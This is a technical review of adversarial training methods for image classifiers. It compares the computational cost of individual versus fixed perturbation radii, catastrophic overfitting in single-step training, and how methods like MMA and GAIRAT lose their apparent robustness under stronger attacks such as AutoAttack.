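Fakorede and colleagues write that MMA and IAAT "perform an exhaustive search" for suitable radii, while their own rules assign them with no extra computation. The claim about their own rules is nearly right. MWPB adds about 3% to the computation for an update, and only in the last 30 of 110 epochs, so it adds less than 1% over the whole run. With TRADES it could add nothing, since that loss needs the clean predictions anyway.

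However, the description of MMA is wrong. MMA bisects along one direction, which it gets from a single PGD run, and the ten bisection steps take 3.3 combined passes. Most of the other 1.7 extra passes go to computing the clean loss, which is unrelated to choosing a radius. Rerunning PGD at every trial radius would be closer to an exhaustive search and take over six times as much computation as MMA. Rony and colleagues' training on DDN examples, with 100 iterations per update, takes about 101 passes, which is in that range.

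Using only five bisection steps would reduce MMA's total further, from 16.0 to 14.3 passes. With $d_{\max}=32/255$, the bisection starts from an interval at most 33.6/255 wide, so five steps would locate the crossing to within about 1/255. The error in the perturbation's direction would stay the same.

IAAT takes more compute than MMA even though it tests only one or two radii per epoch, because each test is a full PGD run. Elsewhere in the same paper, Fakorede and colleagues say only that MMA's bisection can take more compute than reweighting a radius, and the pass counts support that.

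The length of training can affect total computation as much as the search does. Ding and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 50,000 updates. They also tried 80,000, following Mądry and colleagues, and saw no improvement. The longer schedule would have required 60% more computation, a larger increase than MMA's search and extra loss cause.

### Training times on ImageNet

Balaji and colleagues report how long IAAT took on ImageNet, using Nvidia V100 GPUs:

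| Network | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 92 | 5,888 |
| ResNet-101 | 128 | 78 | 9,984 |
| ResNet-152 | 128 | 94 | 12,032 |

There are no reported times for fixed-radius training on the same hardware, so the table doesn't show how much time the individual radii added, but the pass counts allow an estimate. The training attack had 30 steps, which makes 31 passes per update with a fixed radius. IAAT chose its radii with a weaker 10-step attack, which raised the total to between 41.7 and 52.0 passes. Choosing them with a 30-step attack would have raised it to between 61.7 and 92.0.

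The first 30 of the 110 epochs were a warm-up with one radius for all images, which took the same number of passes as fixed-radius training. Over the whole run, IAAT therefore needed about 25% to 49% more passes than fixed-radius training. If time is proportional to passes, a fixed-radius ResNet-50 would have taken 62 to 74 hours to train on the same 64 GPUs.

Balaji and colleagues list the minimum radius of 4/255 as a second way to speed up training. It is hard to see how this saves time within an update, since IAAT applies the minimum after the test attacks have finished. It might reduce the number of epochs needed, but they don't report a comparison. They also computed the training attacks at 16-bit precision, which would speed up fixed-radius training too.

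### Single-step training and its collapse

Shortening the attack saves much more computation. With a single step, an update takes two combined passes instead of eleven. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* puts the computation for DDG, its single-step method with rank-based radii, at about a tenth of that for multi-step methods. That ratio matches the attack alone. With the weight update and a forward pass to rank the images included, DDG needs about 2.3 combined passes, or about a fifth of the multi-step total.

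Testing radii with ten-step PGD, as IAAT does, would add more than ten passes to these two and eliminate the saving in computation. A single-step method therefore has to choose its radii or step sizes from quantities that training already computes or that take little extra computation.

Single-step adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few epochs, and often within one. Accuracy under the single-step training attack rises at the same time and can exceed clean accuracy, so the network would appear more robust to anyone monitoring only that attack.

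A curved loss can produce this result. Suppose that along the attack direction, with distances in units of 1/255, the loss rises above its clean value by

$$\Delta L(t)=t-\frac{t^2}{8},$$

and that the prediction changes once the rise exceeds 1.5. Perturbations between 2 and 6 then succeed. A single step of 8 passes over that whole range and lands where the loss is back at its clean value, so training on that point does nothing to remove the weakness. A step of 3 would have found it. Larger radii are riskier because a single step relies on the loss continuing to rise all the way, and a longer step leaves more room for it to turn down.

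*SORA* reports a similar pattern in a network that collapsed after training at 8/255. The network's accuracy under single-step attacks dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, meaning the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular lengths instead of all perturbations inside the ball.

### Adapting the step size: SORA

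The method in *SORA* shortens the step when the loss curves. Let $g$ be the gradient at the randomly displaced starting image, $p$ the signs of its entries, and $g'$ the gradient at the altered image. The next step size is

$$\alpha^*=\min\!\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right),\qquad v=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1},$$

or simply $\alpha_{\max}$ if $v$ is 1 or more. The ratio $v$ compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at the start. In the example above, a step of 2 halves the slope, so $v=0.5$. Setting $\alpha_0$ to that step length gives $\alpha^*=2/(1-0.5)=4$, exactly where the loss peaks.

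In practice, SORA fixes $\alpha_0$ at 0.02, or 5.1/255, and uses a running average of $v$. With a radius of 8/255, the cap $\alpha_{\max}$ is 16/255, so the step is shorter than the cap only when the average of $v$ is below about 0.68. The attack then draws a random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value.

SORA's adjustment adds almost no computation. The weight update already sends gradients back through the network, and extending them by one layer to the input gives $g'$. Because $g'$ is available too late to change the current attack, SORA applies the result to the next batch. All the images in a batch share one $\alpha^*$, so SORA adapts to the state of the network and not to individual examples.

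On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, the single-step method with stronger noise, reached 74.86% and 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, the gap in robustness was much smaller, with 18.56% for SORA and 15.52% for N-FGSM, although SORA's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher.

Removing the adaptive step size on PathMNIST lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.35%. This small drop is little evidence that variation within each perturbation prevents collapse, though the step size still varied between batches. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha^*$ stayed at its maximum after a few early batches, so the adaptation had almost no effect there.

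### Do a few images trigger the collapse?

*SORA* justifies using one step size for all images by pointing out that catastrophic overfitting compromises every image, not just isolated ones. The experiments behind DDG suggest that a few images may start it. When *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* raised the radius to 12/255 for only four low-confidence images in a batch of 128, training could collapse. Both findings can be true if damage that begins with a few images spreads through the shared weights.

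DDG did not collapse on CIFAR-10, but its individual radii don't explain why, because the version with one radius for all images also remained robust. At a base radius of 8/255, the rest of the method was apparently enough to prevent collapse.

These experiments suggest that MWPB would be safer than SDWPB in single-step training. MWPB shrinks the radius for misclassified images, as DDG does, whereas SDWPB can enlarge it.

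### The cost of tuning

Pass counts leave out the runs needed to choose a method's settings. For MWPB and SDWPB, Fakorede and colleagues chose the constant $\alpha$, which controls how much the radii vary, separately for each dataset and loss:

| Dataset | Standard loss, MWPB / SDWPB | TRADES, MWPB / SDWPB | MART, MWPB / SDWPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
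| Tiny ImageNet | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.80 |
| SVHN | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.70 |

For MWPB, the largest possible radius therefore ranges from 9.3/255 to 16.1/255. Trying five values of $\alpha$ in separate runs would take more than five times as much computation as one fixed-radius run, which is far more than MMA's search adds. Because the first 80 epochs don't depend on $\alpha$, saving the network at that point and repeating only the last 30 epochs for each value would take 230 epochs in total instead of 550.

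MMA's main setting is the threshold $d_{\max}$, which affects its results much less than the radius affects fixed-radius training. Ding and colleagues tried three thresholds and eight fixed radii on CIFAR-10. Running each setting once would take a total of up to 48 passes per image and update for MMA and 88 for fixed-radius training. A developer who knows the test radius can avoid most of that computation by starting with a single fixed-radius run.

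For IAAT, Balaji and colleagues set the radius increment $\gamma$ to 1.9/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, about a quarter of the warm-up radius in each case. They set the smoothing constant $\beta$ to 0.1 on both. Training on a new dataset could start with the same ratio and the same $\beta$, but their ablations vary only the warm-up, so the effect of a poor choice of $\gamma$ or $\beta$ is unknown.

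Tuning matters most for single-step methods because repeated runs can use up most of the computation they save. Five single-step runs together take ten passes per image and update, almost as many as one ten-step run. DDG's thresholds depend on the batch size. With the published settings, about seven images in each batch get the smallest radius, which is 5% of a batch of 128 but under 3% of a batch of 256.

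*SORA* argues that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning, and it keeps its own settings fixed across six datasets and four types of network. Its search for better settings for the competing methods found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing significantly worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

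## Which methods remain robust under strong attacks?

Many of the gains described so far were measured as accuracy under PGD, often with only 20 steps. PGD can miss an adversarial example that another attack would find within the same radius, and some methods that treat images individually seem to make such failures more common. When other researchers ran stronger attacks, several of these methods were less accurate than ordinary fixed-radius training.

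### How PGD can overstate robustness

PGD normally tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_x f_k-\nabla_x f_y\big).$$

The gradient pushes the input towards each wrong class $k$ with a weight equal to that class's probability $p_k$. If the network is extremely confident, these probabilities are tiny and the gradient may be rounded to zero. If the wrong classes have similar probabilities, the step combines their directions and may not quickly reduce the correct class's lead over any one of them. The attack may also move towards the most probable wrong class when another class's boundary is closer.

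Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations when the step size is fixed, so the number of steps is a misleading measure of the attack's strength. When they compared attacks on 43 models trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. It fell to 48.53% when APGD used a ratio of score differences instead of the cross-entropy.

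A network can also learn to resist the specific loss used in its training attack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) kept the training radius at 8/255 and changed only this loss. Under a 40-step PGD attack on the difference between class scores, a model trained with cross-entropy attacks had 53.87% accuracy and one trained against the score difference had 54.72%. Under AutoAttack combined with a further targeted attack, their accuracies were 50.80% and 48.79%. The second model looked better on the weaker test but was less robust, so misleading gradients can arise with a single fixed radius too.

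### MMA under AutoAttack

Ding and colleagues had tested their MMA-32 model with hundreds of PGD attacks and reported 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 41.44%. The table compares this model with the published fixed-radius model from Mądry and colleagues, using Croce and Hein's measurements:

| Attack at 8/255 | MMA-32 | Fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
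| APGD, ratio loss, any wrong class | 50.26% | 46.03% |
| APGD, ratio loss, nine target classes in turn | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| FAB, nine target classes in turn | 42.47% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

Under the cross-entropy attack, MMA looks more than five points better than the fixed-radius model. Under AutoAttack it is 2.6 points worse.

The table also shows where the original tests fell short. PGD attacks made directly on MMA-32 left 50.20% of images correctly classified, and APGD with the same loss left 50.12%, so better step sizes made almost no difference. Changing to the ratio loss didn't help either when the attack was untargeted. Targeting nine classes in turn lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on MMA-32 but by only 1.8 on the fixed-radius model. Untargeted attacks evidently move in the wrong direction much more often on the MMA model.

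The two models are not perfectly matched. MMA-32 is a considerably narrower network, and its clean accuracy is lower (84.36% versus 87.14%).

MMA's other results dropped less under AutoAttack. In $L_2$ at a radius of 0.5, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%. The model trained on DDN examples scored 66.44%. But two models trained at a fixed $L_2$ radius did better, with 67.68% and 69.24%. On MNIST at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.3, MMA fell from 92.59% to 91.40%. That was higher than the 88.50% of the model from Mądry and colleagues but lower than the 92.81% of TRADES.

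### How GAIRAT's advantage disappeared

GAIRAT, which reweights the losses instead of the radii, had a reported accuracy of 53.76% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, seven points above standard adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed one thing in the attack. They multiplied the network's scores by 10 before computing the loss, which leaves every prediction the same:

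| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| FAT | 88.18% | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The change made the attack much stronger on GAIRAT and weaker on the other two models. When each model is judged by its lower result, GAIRAT was nearly three points less robust than fixed-radius training. An attack with 200 very small PGD steps had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer run of the original attack would not have revealed the weakness.

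Hitaj and colleagues explain that larger scores restore a useful gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so making the gradient larger matters only where it had been rounded to zero. The change in the gradient's direction may matter more. If the correct class leads the strongest wrong class by 0.2 and the other eight by 0.6, the strongest wrong class has only 16% of the total weight in the cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises its share to 87%, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. If GAIRAT's scores are unusually close together, this would explain why enlarging them helps. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein rescaled had scores that were too large.

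GAIRAT's best AutoAttack result, about 59%, came from a model trained with extra images. In Croce and Hein's tests, a 2019 model that used the same extra images without GAIRAT's weights had already reached 59.53%. GAIRAT's high score is probably due to the extra images rather than the weighting.

### The methods side by side

Fakorede and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, a WideResNet-34-10. All the attacks have a radius of 8/255:

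| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 86.21% | 56.12% | 54.95% | 61.05% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 57.59% | 59.87% | 44.52% |
| GAIRAT | 85.41% | 60.76% | 45.02% | 52.32% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 86.81% | 60.49% | 51.45% | 59.25% | 47.11% |
| AWP | 85.36% | 58.04% | 55.92% | 62.57% | 53.92% |
| MWPB | 86.82% | 59.18% | 57.36% | 63.07% | 54.16% |
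| MWPB with AWP | 87.61% | 61.56% | 58.54% | 64.11% | 56.02% |

Fixed-radius training has the lowest accuracy under PGD, but under AutoAttack it beats MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL by 5 to 10 points. It also beats WAT, another method that reweights the losses, which reaches 50.01% under AutoAttack. Only MWPB, AWP and their combination do better than fixed-radius training under AutoAttack in the table.

Weaker attacks can suggest that a model is less robust than it appears. SPSA only estimates gradients, so it should reduce accuracy less than an attack that computes them exactly. On GAIRAT and MAIL it reduces accuracy more than PGD does, which suggests that these models' gradients point PGD in poor directions. Both models also lose far more accuracy than the others when the attack switches from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner loss. MMA shows neither sign, yet AutoAttack finds successful perturbations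 for another 13% of test images on that model, so passing both checks does not establish that a model is robust.

MMA and MWPB both give larger radii to images that are easier to classify, so that can't explain why one gains and the other loses. Fakorede and colleagues point to another difference, which is that MMA tries to place each altered image on the decision boundary, whereas MWPB can push images well beyond it. MWPB also perturbs misclassified images, while MMA trains on them only in their clean form. Either difference could matter, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

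AWP, the weight-perturbation method, uses one image radius throughout and gains almost as much as MWPB. Combining the two works better than either alone, so their benefits seem to be at least partly different. MWPB also helps against $L_2$ attacks, although training uses $L_\infty$ attacks. Under an $L_2$ version of AutoAttack with a radius of 128/255, it raised robust accuracy from 58.52% to 61.09%.

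The team that developed MWPB ran this comparison, so it helps to check it against independent results. The low rankings of MMA and GAIRAT agree with tests by Croce and Hein and by Hitaj and colleagues. The advantage of MWPB over fixed-radius training is less certain, because the baseline depends heavily on how it is trained. With a WideResNet-34-10 and a fixed radius, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for the model from Mądry and colleagues, and Fakorede and colleagues measured 51.92% for their own. Yang, Kong and Kim reached 53.98% with 87.02% clean accuracy, almost the same as MWPB on both measures. A well-trained fixed-radius model can therefore match MWPB, although MWPB might also improve with better training settings.

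### IAAT, CAT and FAT

Neither Croce and Hein nor Fakorede and colleagues tested IAAT, CAT or FAT with AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues leave IAAT out of their table and say that its reported accuracy under PGD is lower than that of standard adversarial training. This is true of Balaji and colleagues' ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but not of their WideResNet, whose accuracy under 1,000-step PGD was 1.7 points higher with IAAT.

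The large drop in CAT's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss is a warning sign, as it was for GAIRAT and MAIL. CAT's second version lost only 1.5 points, but its training loss includes the difference between scores, which the Carlini–Wagner attack also uses. This version may therefore have learned to resist both test losses without becoming equally resistant to other attacks.

The evidence for FAT's robustness is stronger. Its accuracy hardly changes between PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, and Hitaj and colleagues found that multiplying its scores by factors from 0.01 to 100 did not make PGD more effective. However, their attacks did not target each wrong class in turn, as AutoAttack did when it revealed MMA's weakness. FAT does improve clean accuracy, but whether it reduces robustness remains uncertain without a targeted test.

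### Would one larger radius do as well?

MWPB gives images different radii and also makes the radii larger on average. If the output margin averages 0.5 over the training images, the mean radius is at least 8.4/255 with $\alpha=0.1$ and at least 10.7/255 with $\alpha=0.58$. The larger mean alone might produce some of the 2.5-point gain in AutoAttack accuracy between these settings.

SDWPB makes this more plausible, because it did about as well as MWPB on CIFAR-10 and its formula never sets a radius below 8/255. On a ResNet-18, its radii ranged from about 8.1/255 to about 14.5/255, while MWPB's ranged from 4.6/255 to 14.1/255.

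Fakorede and colleagues did not train a network with one radius equal to MWPB's average. The nearest substitute comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which trained networks at slightly larger fixed radii and attacked them all at 8/255, with AutoAttack and the further targeted attack:

| Training radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
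|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |

Without extra data, raising the radius to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. MWPB without its warm-up increased robust accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8. A larger fixed radius might therefore explain about half of MWPB's gain, although the two teams used different training settings. Most of the benefit came from the first increase, to 8.8/255, so a further increase might add little. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, the total gain was less than 0.4 points.

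In the PGD tests by Ding and colleagues, increasing the fixed training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 points. Training at 16/255 gave slightly lower robust accuracy than training at 8/255. MWPB loses much less clean accuracy for a similar gain, which suggests that giving larger radii to confidently classified images is better than giving them to every image.

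In the 2020 experiments, larger fixed radii didn't bring a similar improvement with the TRADES loss, although the paper doesn't report the figures. With MWPB, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.42 increased the robust accuracy of TRADES from 53.76% to 54.38%. If a larger average radius doesn't help TRADES, the extra 0.6 points may come from the individual radii. The gain is small, and this inference depends on combining results from two teams.

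The same question remains open for other methods. Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT only with fixed radii up to 8/255, although IAAT's average radius was about 11/255. DDG keeps its average radius near 8/255 and gained little from individual radii under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but individual radii may affect single-step training differently.

A direct test of MWPB would be to shuffle its radii among the images in each batch. This would preserve the average and spread of the radii but remove their dependence on the network's confidence in each image. If the shuffled version did as well as MWPB under AutoAttack, matching radii to images would add nothing. If it did as well as one fixed radius but worse than MWPB, the matching would explain MWPB's advantage.

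### One test radius or an average over many

Testing at 8/255 favours methods tuned to that radius, such as MWPB, whereas MMA tries to increase the average margin. In Ding and colleagues' PGD tests, MMA-32 averaged 2.5 points higher than PGD-8 over the eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255.

The advantage is uneven across the range. In percentage points, MMA-32's lead over PGD-8 was:

| 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 | 24/255 | 28/255 | 32/255 |
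|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | +0.7 | +4.9 | +6.6 | +5.5 | +3.2 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

About 85% of the total lead comes from the three radii between 12/255 and 20/255, where the PGD tests may overstate robustness. Transferred attacks showed that direct PGD misses far more adversarial examples on MMA-32 at 16/255 than at 8/255, and AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by another 5.7 points at 8/255. A similar or larger drop at 16/255 could remove most of MMA's lead there, depending on how much accuracy PGD-8 also lost. Averaging over radii suits MMA's purpose better than a single score, but it still requires strong attacks at every radius.

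The average also depends on the range of radii. Perturbations of about 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, so at the two largest radii in this comparison, a network may get credit for keeping labels that are no longer correct. Ending the range at 16/255 would reduce MMA-32's average lead from 2.5 to 2.3 points, and ending it at 8/255 would put PGD-8 ahead.

Scionis and colleagues argue that model rankings based on a single radius are unstable. When they varied the $L_2$ radius on CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. On ImageNet in $L_\infty$, all ten models moved by at least two places. Few accuracy curves in that norm cross at radii larger than the standard one, so many of these changes may come from smaller radii.

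They propose the Defense Optimality Index as an alternative. It compares a model's robust accuracy at each radius with the highest that any model in the comparison reaches, and measures the shortfall over the whole range of radii. A model that is second best at every radius can therefore rank above one that is best at 8/255 and poor elsewhere. The index removes the need to choose a single radius, but a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

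### RobustBench and the size of the gains

RobustBench still ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one radius, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues treat it as the common standard that their method aims to improve on. By 2022 it listed more than 120 defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it shows the lowest known robust accuracy beside each AutoAttack result, so it can record results from later, stronger attacks.

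The largest improvements on this benchmark have come from more data and larger networks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to fixed-radius training raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%, a gain more than three times as large as MWPB's over its own baseline. Averaging the network's weights over training added 1.4 points, and replacing the standard loss with TRADES added 1.1.

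The paper's best model without extra data reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. It combined TRADES, weight averaging, a different activation function and a much larger network. With extra data, the paper's models were the first to pass 60%. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 73.7% in their study of how robustness grows with model size and data.

The benefit of a larger fixed radius shrank by almost two thirds when extra data became available. If MWPB works partly by enlarging the average radius, its gain could shrink in the same way, and a test on a small network with 50,000 training images would then overstate what it adds to a leading model. Individual radii may still help large models, since MWPB also improved a model that already used AWP.
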